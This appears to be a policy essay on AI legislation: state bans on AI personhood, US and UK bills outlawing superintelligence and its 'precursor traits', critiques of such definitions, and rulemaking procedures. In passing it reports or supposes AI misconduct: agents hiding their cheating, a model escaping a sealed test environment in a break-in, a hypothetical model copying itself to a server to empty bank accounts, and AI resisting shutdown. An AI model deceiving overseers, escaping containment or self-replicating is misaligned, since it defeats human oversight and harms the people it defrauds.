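Another argument for AI rights depends on an AI's goals, whether or not it has feelings. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that an AI with goals of its own, and no lawful way to pursue them, has little to lose from conflict with people. They suggest that limited rights to make contracts, own property and sue could make peaceful cooperation more attractive to it. Several states have ruled out such rights or are considering doing so.

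### State laws against AI personhood

A legal person can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The term covers companies as well as human beings. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that prevent AI systems from having this status, and the Missouri and Ohio bills would also settle by law whether AI is sentient.

| State | Measure | Denies legal personhood? | Declares AI non-sentient? | Status |
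|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 law | Yes | No | Enacted |
| North Dakota | 2023 law | Yes | No | Enacted |
| Utah | 2024 law | Yes | No | Enacted; facing a court challenge |
| Missouri | HB 1769 | Yes | Yes | Bill in the 2026 session |
| Ohio | HB 469 | Yes | Yes | In a House committee in November 2026 |

Concerns other than AI also shaped the enacted laws. Utah's also denies personhood to land, bodies of water, plants and animals, among other things. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, an essay in The Regulatory Review by Tony Rost of the organisation The Harder Problem, traces a similar bill in Washington State to a dispute over a river. Voters in Everett had given the Snohomish River legal rights in November 2024, and three months later a state representative proposed a ban on legal personhood that covered AI along with weather and astronomical objects. Washington, South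 Carolina and Missouri have considered bills that copy Utah's list of 11 categories.

The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* deals only with AI and shows the purpose of these measures more clearly. It would prevent AI systems from marrying, owning property or serving as company directors. The owner or user who directed or employed a system would be responsible for any harm it caused, and developers could be liable for defects. Any attempt to blame only the AI would be void, and a company could not escape liability by calling its system "aligned" or "ethically trained", or by setting up a subsidiary with too little money to pay damages.

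The similar Ohio bill had not left its House committee by late November, according to the Ohio Legislature's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*. Oklahoma's House passed a bill of this kind by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Rost reports that its sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI".

This concern about liability is reasonable. If a delivery company could make its driving software a legal person with $100 in the bank, an injured pedestrian might win a lawsuit and collect only $100. Denying the software personhood keeps the company responsible.

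Declaring AI non-sentient adds little to this protection, because the law already separates sentience from liability. A dog can feel pain, but its owner pays when it bites someone, while a corporation is a legal person that pays its own debts despite feeling nothing. Missouri could delete the sentence on sentience, and its liability rules would protect the injured pedestrian just as well.

The rules would be harder to apply to an AI system that had escaped. If a model copied itself to a rented server and emptied bank accounts, its owner could argue that nobody had "directed or employed" that copy. Under the Missouri bill, a victim could still try to show that the owner had failed to supervise the system or that the developer had designed it badly, neither of which depends on whether the model is sentient.

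A declaration of non-sentience could also make a later safety law ineffective. The Missouri and Ohio bills would both bar anyone from considering an AI system self-aware. If either state later required developers to report self-aware AI, a developer could answer that no such system exists under state law. A requirement to report shutdown avoidance would not have this problem. Neither bill could stop the Pentagon from applying amendment 159, since federal law overrides conflicting state law.

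### Settling a factual question by decree

Rost objects that these measures treat an open scientific question as permanently settled. None has an expiry date or a procedure for reviewing new evidence, and none distinguishes current AI from future AI. Rost accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness, but he cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI would have some form of inner experience within a decade. When a reporter asked the sponsor of Ohio's bill how he could be sure that AI would never have such experience, he cited the religious doctrine that humans bear God's image, which no experiment could disprove.

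This objection applies more strongly to the Ohio and Missouri bills, which would declare AI non-sentient, than to the laws enacted in Idaho and Utah. That declaration could be factually false even if a legislature passed it. Idaho and Utah decided whom their courts will treat as persons, which is a legal choice and cannot be scientifically false. A legislature might reasonably deny personhood even to a conscious AI, as most do to animals.

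Rost also overstates how permanent the laws are, because a legislature can repeal any of them. The practical worry is that it may never do so. To show how a law can discourage research without banning it, he cites the Dickey Amendment of 1996, which barred America's public health agency from using certain funds to promote gun control. Funding for research on gun violence fell by 96 percent. The comparison is weak, as Rost partly concedes, because the AI measures do not restrict research funding. Universities and companies could still study AI consciousness under any of them.

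The Nonhuman Rights Project, which seeks legal rights for animals, has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it violates the separation of powers. A victory could reopen the question of personhood in the state's courts even without new evidence about AI.

Rost suggests that such laws should expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a new assessment by a body such as the National Academies should trigger a mandatory review. Letting the liability rules expire would be risky, since a distracted legislature could fail to renew them and leave victims worse off. A state could avoid this by making the liability rules permanent and giving an expiry date only to the declaration about sentience.

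Rost's other model is Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. The Act creates an expert committee and also specifies which animals qualify. It covers vertebrates, along with octopuses, crabs and their relatives, and lets a minister add other invertebrates by regulation. Rost incorrectly describes it as creating the committee instead of deciding which species qualify.

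## Bans that turn on a definition of superintelligence

Some lawmakers want to stop companies from ever building certain AI systems, sentient or not. They fear that if a machine could outthink people and act against them, people would have no chance to correct the mistake of building it. A ban on building such a machine has to define it before it exists, so the definition can't depend on deaths or bad behaviour. The bills define it mainly by what it would be able to do.

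Leading scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have also called for a ban. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a bill to stop the construction of new AI data centres, quotes their appeal. They want governments to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar propose a permanent ban without these conditions, so any mistake in its definition would last until Congress passed another law.

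### Three characteristics at once

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has all of the following characteristics, or that someone could easily modify to have them:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, including decision-making and learning.
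- It can potentially change or improve its own functions in ways that could plausibly get around human control, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

A model that wrote brilliant legal briefs but needed a new instruction every ten minutes would not be autonomous for long enough. A mining robot that worked alone for a year would be, but it would fail at most other tasks. The words "potentially" and "could plausibly" loosen the condition about self-modification, so a model that writes good training code might meet it without having altered itself.

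This definition carries no penalty. If the Energy Department's tests suggested that superintelligence was likely, the department would propose ways of "preventing or managing" it, possibly including nationalisation.

### What changes when "and" becomes "or"

The summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September 2026 gives two alternative tests for superintelligence, and a system would need to meet only one. The first covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The second covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

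Suppose a model answers questions as well as professionals do in most subjects but cannot take actions or remember earlier conversations. It would meet the ability test, so the ban would cover it. The Hawley–Blumenthal definition probably would not cover it, because the model cannot work alone for long. The words "easily be modified" might still bring it under that definition, since engineers routinely turn a chatbot into an agent by adding tools and a memory file. If that took an afternoon and worked well, the model might have all three characteristics.

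The change to "or" also has the advantage of covering dangerous systems with narrow abilities. A system built only for hacking and military planning might be able to disable a government, yet be bad at medicine, law and cookery. The Hawley–Blumenthal definition would miss this system because the system doesn't match people across most tasks, but the disempowerment test would cover it. A drafter who wanted to include it without banning the harmless chatbot could keep the disempowerment test and delete the ability test.

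Sanders' description of superintelligence when he announced the ban was closer to the Hawley–Blumenthal definition. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* quotes his post on X, in which he called it a mind "smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control". This description combines great ability with independence, and requires more ability than the summary does.

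The ability test may also have changed before the sponsors unveiled the bill on 23 September. Cappelletti, whose news agency received the bill first, reports that it covers a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. Roll Call uses the same verb, and neither report mentions AI that only matches people. A system exactly as good as a human professional at everything would meet the test in the summary but not the one in these reports.

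### Precursor traits and prison terms

The full text is now available as Senate bill S. 5493, which bans much more than superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), it also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics, and any one of them is enough for a system to be banned. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call also lists a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

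A system could therefore fall under the ban by meeting the ability test, meeting the disempowerment test, or having any one of the six traits. Some of these traits are much more common than superintelligence. Poker programs, for example, have bluffed professional players for years. A court might exclude a poker program because bluffing at cards could not lead to superintelligence, but it would have to use the general words "could lead to" to narrow a trait that Congress had listed by name.

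Reason reports that the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a prohibited system, even inside a company. The maximum prison term would be 20 years, which the sponsors' summary compares to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. The new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities from other systems.

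The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, people generally act recklessly when they know of a serious risk and unjustifiably ignore it. This matters for AI because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. Suppose an engineer forecasts a 20 percent chance that a training run will produce a model that can automate AI research. Starting the run could be reckless even if the engineer hopes it won't produce such a model.

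The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until the new department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building a system and obtain approval before releasing it. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports other AI safety bills, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban, calling for "a more measured approach".

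### Alex Sobel's bill in Britain

In the same month, the British Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. The bill, as quoted in Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, covers systems that can seriously damage British security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". This resembles the disempowerment test in the American bill and does not compare AI with human intelligence.

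An AI that surpassed every living mathematician would not meet this definition unless it could also threaten the authorities. A narrow hacking system might meet it if it could disable the police and the armed forces. Courts would have to decide how much damage is serious and whether a system that could defeat one authority for one day qualifies, but not what counts as human-level thinking. "Circumvent" is particularly weak, since tax evaders circumvent an authority without endangering national security. The definition excludes such cases mainly by requiring serious damage.

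Sobel told Parliament that superintelligent AI would be "an entity in its own right", able to improve itself, replicate itself and resist being shut down. The quoted definition requires none of these abilities, so a system that could neutralise the authorities would qualify even if it could not replicate itself.

The bill would also require monitoring and restriction of precursors to superintelligence, and would create criminal offences punishable by large fines or imprisonment. The government would have to seek an international agreement aimed at a global ban on developing, deploying and operating such systems. The American bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department to pursue international agreements. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links both bills to fears that increasingly powerful systems will escape human control.

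Sobel's is a private member's bill, introduced by an individual MP and not by the government. Such bills very rarely become law, because Parliament gives them little time and the government usually doesn't support them.

| Proposal | What the AI must be able to do | Conditions needed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Work autonomously for long periods; match or exceed people across most tasks; potentially modify itself past human control | All three | Testing and advice to Congress |
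| Sanders–Casar summary, 3 September | Match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or disempower humanity | Either | Permanent ban, up to 20 years in prison, corporate death penalty |
| Precursor traits in S. 5493 | Automate AI research, hack past restrictions, help design weapons, deceive people, modify itself, or show another listed trait | Any one of six | Ban on developing, possessing, funding or deploying |
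| Sobel bill | Seriously damage British security by overcoming human authorities | Both the damage and the means | Ban, with fines or imprisonment |

### Measuring self-improvement without banning it

The first precursor trait in S. 5493 concerns recursive self-improvement (RSI). Reason notes that the bill uses the phrase only once and does not define it. Casar wrote "Ban RSI" on X in November and said that a "skinny bill" against it would be a priority in the next Congress and might attract Republicans.

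Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced a bill in August that would first measure how much AI contributes to AI development. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) would let NIST agree to evaluate a frontier developer's model before release only if the developer promised to disclose, on request, how much AI had helped to research and develop that model. The disclosure could include figures the company already keeps, an estimate of how much of this work AI did without human review, and the method behind the estimate. The evaluation would also have to test whether the model could conduct AI research autonomously.

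The estimate of unreviewed work could reveal a change that other figures don't show. Suppose AI writes 95 percent of a company's code this year and employees review all of it. Next year AI writes 98 percent and employees review half of that. AI's share of the code has barely risen, but the share that AI wrote and nobody checked has gone from zero to 49 percent.

NIST would use the disclosures to assess industry trends, which would be difficult if one company counted lines of code and another counted completed experiments. Under the bill, each company would be asked to disclose its method but would not have to use a common one. The bill also gives NIST no power over a developer that refuses to sign an agreement, and a company that found the questions intrusive might stop volunteering its models for evaluation.

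*Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the office of Rep. George Whitesides, presents the bill as a response to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The bill sets no limit on that pace. A later law that did would need a number, which NIST's data could help Congress choose.

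### A government that calls all AI "Super Intelligence"

NIST would be using the word "superintelligence" very differently from the bill's sponsors by the time it collected any data. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The next day, NIST updated its general web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), which now describes the agency's "super intelligence efforts" in research, testing and standards. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the order did not change AI's legal definition.

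Roll Call gives the more common meaning, AI that surpasses even artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would equal human reasoning. The two meanings could easily be confused. Suppose a federal hospital asked for bids to supply "Super Intelligence" for scheduling nurses. The Sanders–Casar ban would not cover software that only scheduled nurses, but the winning company's investors might need legal advice to be sure of that, because the product's name would sound almost identical to that of a banned one.

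The new vocabulary would be especially awkward in negotiations over the international ban that Sanders and Casar want, because American officials who used their government's official term would appear to be proposing a ban on all AI. A treaty would need its own definition and probably a different word.

### Whether models on sale already qualify

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders announced his ban. Axios reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If AGI means AI that equals human reasoning, Brockman was suggesting that the model might "match" human performance, and the ban as summarized that day would have prohibited such a model.

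Replacing "match or exceed" with "exceed" might not solve OpenAI's problem. The company's 2018 charter describes AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If Brockman was using this definition, Astra might qualify under either version. But a court should not give his remark much weight, because he said only that the model could qualify, and executives have commercial reasons to describe their products generously.

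A better test would compare the model with people, but the result would depend on which people. If testers divided intellectual work into 100 fields, a model might perform at least as well as a typical adult in 90 of them, a typical professional in 60, and the best specialist in 15. It would match human performance in most fields if the standard were a typical adult or professional, but not if it were the best specialist, although a prosecutor could argue that 15 fields are still a "broad range". The testers could also change the result by dividing mathematics into 20 fields and treating nursing as one. Neither the Hawley–Blumenthal definition nor the Sanders–Casar summary specifies which people or fields to use.

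The objection that the bill would ban existing AI is much stronger for the precursor traits. Reason points out that the sponsors' own announcement described today's models as able to "circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "automate research to build smarter AI". The July break-in at Hugging Face supports the hacking claim, and Axios notes that OpenAI's agents also tried to hide their cheating, which suggests they can deceive people. The strongest current models therefore very probably have at least one of the six traits, even if they fail the ability test.

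The trait about AI research is harder to assess. Reason cites an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Reason accepts that people could debate whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but argues that "automate" needs no such qualification. That argument depends on whether a system must automate the whole research process or only part of it. Software has automated parts of AI research for decades, so a court would have good reason to require more than partial automation.

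A simple model shows how much acceleration is possible before AI automates everything. Suppose researchers do their tasks one after another, and AI takes over a fraction *p* of the work and does it *k* times as fast. Then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

If AI works ten times as fast as people, it doubles the pace of research once it does about 56 percent of the work. At 90 percent, research goes about 5.3 times as fast, and the remaining human work takes more than half the time. A model could therefore greatly accelerate research while people still did an essential part of it. METR's estimate is of how fast models improved, not how fast researchers worked, so it can't be used to determine how close Anthropic is to either figure.

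If the bill permanently bans most of today's strongest models, as supporters might argue it should, the temporary pause and the approval system would have few advanced systems left to govern. A court might therefore read the traits narrowly so that the pause still has a purpose. Congress could avoid the problem by stating how capable a system must be before each trait counts.

### A margin below the danger point

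Defenders of a low threshold can reasonably reply that a ban on dangerous AI has to apply before the AI becomes dangerous, because measurements contain errors and models improve after training. On a hypothetical scale where a system becomes uncontrollable at 100, a model that scores 76 today could reach 101 if tests underestimate it by 10 points and better agent software later adds 15. The legal limit should then be no higher than 75, even though most models that score 76 would be harmless.

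Other laws work this way. Drivers break the law when their blood alcohol exceeds a limit, even if they drive home safely. International inspectors classify uranium as highly enriched at 20 percent, although weapons typically use about 90 percent, partly because reaching 20 percent takes most of the work needed to reach 90. The sponsors' comparison with nuclear weapons supports their case here, because preventing someone from building a bomb requires acting before it is finished.

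The reply justifies "match or exceed" better than the whole list of precursors. AI that matches people at most tasks, including AI research, might soon help build something that exceeds them, but AI that can deceive people and do little else may be far from superintelligence.

Alcohol and uranium limits also have numbers that people can check. Superintelligence has no comparable scale, so nobody knows how large a margin words such as "match" and "could lead to" create. That uncertainty makes a margin more necessary, but it also means that engineers could not tell how close they were to committing a crime. Congress could instead put the margin in the approval system, where the new department could set limits for particular tests and revise them as the tests improved. Congress could then reserve prison for developers who knowingly exceeded a published limit, much as drink-driving laws punish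 people for exceeding a set alcohol level.

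## The case against writing these categories into statute

Setting a limit for each test would remove much of the vagueness in these bills, and narrower wording would exclude some harmless systems they now cover. Neither change would satisfy critics who want lawmakers to regulate how people use AI instead of classifying models, or critics who distrust the officials who would set the limits.

### Regulating uses instead of models

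In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill defined its scope. He warned that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, while applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

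The complaint about basic functions is weaker than the one about small models. SB 1047 would have made a developer assess the model itself, because the developer cannot know what customers will do with it. One customer may use it to write a birthday poem and another to probe a water company's network. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* mocks the veto message for finding that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". The mockery is a little unfair, because a size threshold can both miss dangerous models and cover harmless ones.

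Newsom did not object to the definition of critical harm and agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. A year later he signed SB 53, which still selects models by training compute and defines the danger by deaths and damage. Better drafting and lighter duties were evidently enough to persuade him.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go much further and argue that safety is not a property of a model. In *At a glance*, a list of their essays, they compare making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. A business and a fraudster could ask a model for the same polite email about an unpaid invoice, and the model would have no way to distinguish them.

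*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI is unlikely to escape control. It reasons that organisations give a system important work only after it has done lesser work reliably, so a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would soon be shut down and redesigned. The essay calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, and argues that the state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". That objection would apply to a licensing law however carefully it was worded.

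In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan described three marks of "extraordinary" government intervention in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*: restricting an activity before anyone has shown harm, burdening people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypassing normal lawmaking through emergency powers or executive orders. They argue that the more of these marks a measure has, the stronger its justification must be.

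By this standard, the AI Kill Switch Act does much better than the Sanders–Casar ban. The ban has the first two marks because it would forbid systems that have harmed nobody and punish developers for abilities that other people might misuse. An order under the Kill Switch Act can be issued only after an incident, and it applies to the company whose system was involved.

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm whatever its source. They want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, rewards for people who report software flaws, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They think restricting the release of models gains little time, because widely available models are at most a few months behind the best. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports a test consistent with that estimate, in which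 the Chinese model DeepSeek v4 Pro was roughly three to six months behind the Western frontier.

But resilience and rules for developers are compatible. Transformer also reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind asked Congress in June to require DNA screening.

Loss of control is harder for a use-based law to cover because it can happen when nobody is using the model. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, says that the July break-in at Hugging Face began with a security test in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. A law that graded risk by deployment would probably have rated that test as less risky than a chatbot advising bank customers. An op-ed later that month, the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), objected that "good science fiction makes for bad policy". The break-in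 had already happened, though it was far milder than the attack on air traffic control that the op-ed imagined.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own proposals also need some threat definitions. They support early-warning systems and mandatory reporting of adverse events, and companies can't report adverse events until someone defines them. They reject these categories as grounds for licensing models or restricting their release, but they have no evident reason to oppose using them to define what companies must report.

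### Whether officials would gain a veto

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, called the Hawley–Blumenthal bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, which quotes Ball, argues that compulsory testing would take time and money that companies could spend on keeping America ahead. Because AI is a general technology, a delay to one model would hold up the hospitals, schools and software companies waiting to use it.

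A developer that cooperates with the programme needs no approval to deploy its model, although Reason describes the bill as requiring "testing and approval". Officials could still gain a veto in practice, because the bill sets no deadline for the tests and no limit on requests for materials. An official who wanted to stop a release could demand more training data the day before launch.

A staff shortage could cause the same delay by accident. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill provides no new funding, and predicts that its "de facto regulatory scheme" would become an active one. Some supporters hope it would, and MIRI lists as one of the bill's advantages that it would set a precedent for "imposing costs, even small ones, on AI development when necessary".

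A power to block releases could also conflict with the constitutional protection of speech. Mark and Scher argue in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that restricting the release of open models would be a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to either license a film within a short, fixed time or go to court to stop it. Congress could copy this by letting a developer deploy 30 days after submitting a listed set of materials, unless the department had asked a judge to intervene.

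Events in June 2026 strengthened the arguments on both sides. Trump signed an order creating voluntary tests of frontier models. On 12 June, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from public use. Ball complained of "about 90 minutes' notice", according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he called the result a licensing system in which "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed".

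Defenders of legislation draw the opposite lesson, because officials blocked a model when there was no statute on frontier AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, criticises the government for improvising with laws meant for other purposes and giving Anthropic no due process. Lieu likewise argues that officials without defined thresholds resort to blunt tools. A company facing an order under the Kill Switch Act could at least dispute whether a listed incident had occurred and appeal to a court. But the bill would leave export law unchanged, so the government could still use that law whenever the new power was inconvenient.

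Most of these objections concern what officials may do after making a finding, and a bill could meet them without changing its threat definition. According to Transformer, OpenAI, which Ball has since joined, wants compulsory federal evaluation of the most capable models but does not want the government to have the power to "approve or block deployments". Ball's liability proposal would protect developers from some lawsuits over misuse. *Liability for misuse of models* explains that this protection would not cover a loss of control, such as a model escaping from a test and defrauding people. A court would need a definition of loss of control to apply that exception.

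### Harms to workers, consumers and minorities

Civil rights groups, unions and consumer advocates worry that dramatic categories distract lawmakers from harm AI is already doing. In Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025), Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union criticized a senator's AI plan for focusing too little on banking, education, employment and housing. Narayanan and Kapoor also think discrimination, job losses and mass surveillance matter far more than catastrophic risks if AI is a normal technology.

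It is hard to measure how much attention one bill takes from another, but the Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 contained a visible trade. It offered federal rules on catastrophic risk and would have barred states from regulating AI model development for three years. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, who objected that states would lose present and future laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection "for nothing in return". The leaders of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union answered the draft with a "hard no".

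Haworth may overstate how many laws the draft would have displaced, since the draft exempted generally applicable laws and some rules on what happens after deployment. But Representative Trahan's office accepted that the draft would override a California law requiring companies to summarise their training data. Bullock, who supports federal rules on frontier models, also opposed the draft as written. He would accept a version that replaced only the state laws on catastrophic risk. That change would answer this objection without altering the threat definition.

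Legislatures can also deal with both kinds of harm. Newsom wrote in his veto message that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days. Not all campaigners on present harms see a conflict. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Accountable Tech, which campaigns against the power of technology companies, called the veto "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies".

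Adding present harms to a catastrophe bill helps less than it seems to. Senator Josh Hawley's office promotes the Hawley-Blumenthal bill as covering civil liberties and labour protections in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025). Yet a bank could unfairly reject loan applicants with software trained on far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and testing a large model in a laboratory would not reveal how a particular bank used it. The use-based approach works much better here because a regulator can identify the bank as the user and inspect it. Venzke recommended Senator Edward Markey's AI Civil Rights Act, which would have banned discriminatory algorithms regardless of their size.

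### Who gains from the wording

Legislators consult experts who work for large developers, and these companies can afford lawyers that small rivals cannot. Critics therefore suspect them of favouring definitions that burden competitors and open-weight models, which anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that licences and bans on open weights concentrate the market. That objection would apply even if no company had lobbied for these rules.

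Small companies have reason to worry about the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which has no revenue minimum and covers anyone who "substantially modifies" a system above the compute threshold. If a ten-person company adapted a very large open-weight model for law firms, it might have to join the programme and, if so, would owe at least $1 million for each day it failed to comply. With annual revenue of $5 million, it would take in less than $14,000 a day. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day and could easily pay the same fine.

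The Kill Switch Act shows how drafting can reduce this problem. Its $500 million revenue minimum excludes small companies, and it exempts anyone who provides a system solely for personal, academic or non-commercial use. A group that published a model's weights and earned nothing from them would have no duties under the Act.

There is little evidence that large developers are using definitions against rivals, because the companies disagree and often try to narrow the rules. Transformer describes two rival political networks, one that opposes most regulation and has received donations from OpenAI's president, and another that favours safety rules and has Anthropic's backing. NetChoice, an industry group, objected that the June draft's audits could expose trade secrets. The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* reports that Anthropic's Jack Clark called some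 of the act's key definitions "overly broad/unclear", and connects his criticism to the burden on smaller developers. Supporters of SB 1047 blame industry influence for the veto. Companies do shape these laws, but in these cases they mostly sought weaker duties for themselves.

### Updating a definition by statute or by rule

A revenue minimum protects small companies only while it stays in place, and under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could lower it without asking Congress. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* notes that the department would make the annual updates through CISA, its cybersecurity agency. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Secretary could only propose a change.

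| Question | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Which definitions can the Secretary revise? | "Advanced artificial intelligence system" | "Covered entity" and "covered technology" |
| When? | Whenever the Secretary chooses | Within 90 days of enactment, then every year |
| What puts a revision into effect? | A joint resolution enacted into law | A rule from the department |
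| What happens if Congress does nothing? | The old definition stays | The new definition applies |
| Who can change the threat definitions? | Congress | Congress |

A joint resolution of this kind has to pass both chambers and get the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto, like an ordinary bill. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill creates no faster procedure, so a minority of senators could block an update that most of Congress wanted. The Secretary's proposal would give Congress an expert draft, but Congress could already change the definition by passing a law.

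Delay matters because a fixed computation threshold covers fewer capable models as training becomes more efficient. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 8 × 10²⁶ operations to train when the bill passes would need about 2.7 × 10²⁶ a year later and 0.9 × 10²⁶ after two years. If Congress spent those two years debating a new definition, developers could build equally capable models that fall below the threshold and outside the programme.

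The Kill Switch Act's threshold could become outdated even faster because it is set in dollars. If the price of computing also fell by 30 percent a year, developers could match a $1 billion model for about $54 million after two years, well below the bill's $100 million. An annual rule would let the Secretary lower the threshold in time.

That speed reduces democratic control. The Secretary would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the relevance of a company's work to national security, the abilities of the systems, and how developers make their weights available. But the Secretary could also consider anything else that seemed relevant, and the bill sets no upper or lower limits on the new thresholds. A Secretary could cut the revenue minimum to $5 million, exposing many small companies to shutdown orders, or raise the compute threshold until it exempted a favoured developer.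 Large companies would have a reason to lobby the department every year.

Some checks would remain. Agencies normally have to publish a draft rule and consider public comments, and courts can strike down arbitrary rules. Congress could pass a resolution rejecting the rule, but the president could veto it. A Secretary with the president's support could therefore keep a definition that most of Congress opposed.

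Bullock argues that rulemaking is worth this risk because statutes leave out details that regulators need. Illinois's new law on AI audits refers to "generally accepted auditing standards" but gives no agency explicit authority to set them, and he expects companies to choose the least demanding auditors. He also notes that Elon Musk's xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory safety framework, and that California has no realistic way to make it more informative. The Reason Foundation makes the opposite complaint about the original RAISE Act, arguing that it sidelined the legislature by letting New York's attorney general decide what counted as an "unreasonable risk."

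Under both federal bills, only Congress can change the definition of loss of control. A Secretary therefore cannot rewrite it to cover an unpopular but obedient chatbot. But if AI systems escape supervision in a way that the definition does not list, officials would need a new statute to add it.

Congress could limit the risks of both procedures by letting a new scope definition take effect immediately but expire after a year unless lawmakers approved it. The Secretary could then respond quickly to a fall in training costs, but would have to persuade Congress to make the change last. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* makes a related proposal, which is to require congressional approval for the government's own use of AI in high-risk areas. It argues that Congress cannot settle every choice in advance and should not rely on the executive's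 good faith.

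## What experiments show about AI self-replication

A definition that only Congress can change has to stay useful as AI systems become more capable. Experiments give some idea of how quickly AI systems are getting better at self-replication. Testers can check whether a second copy of a model is running, so self-replication is much easier to study than sentience or ambition.

"Self-replication" can refer to three findings that people often confuse: a model can copy itself when told to, it copies itself when nobody has asked, or its copies keep running and multiplying while people try to delete them. Most researchers would count only the third as loss of control. Most experiments have tested whether a model can copy itself when told to, which is the least alarming of the three.

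### Copying on instruction

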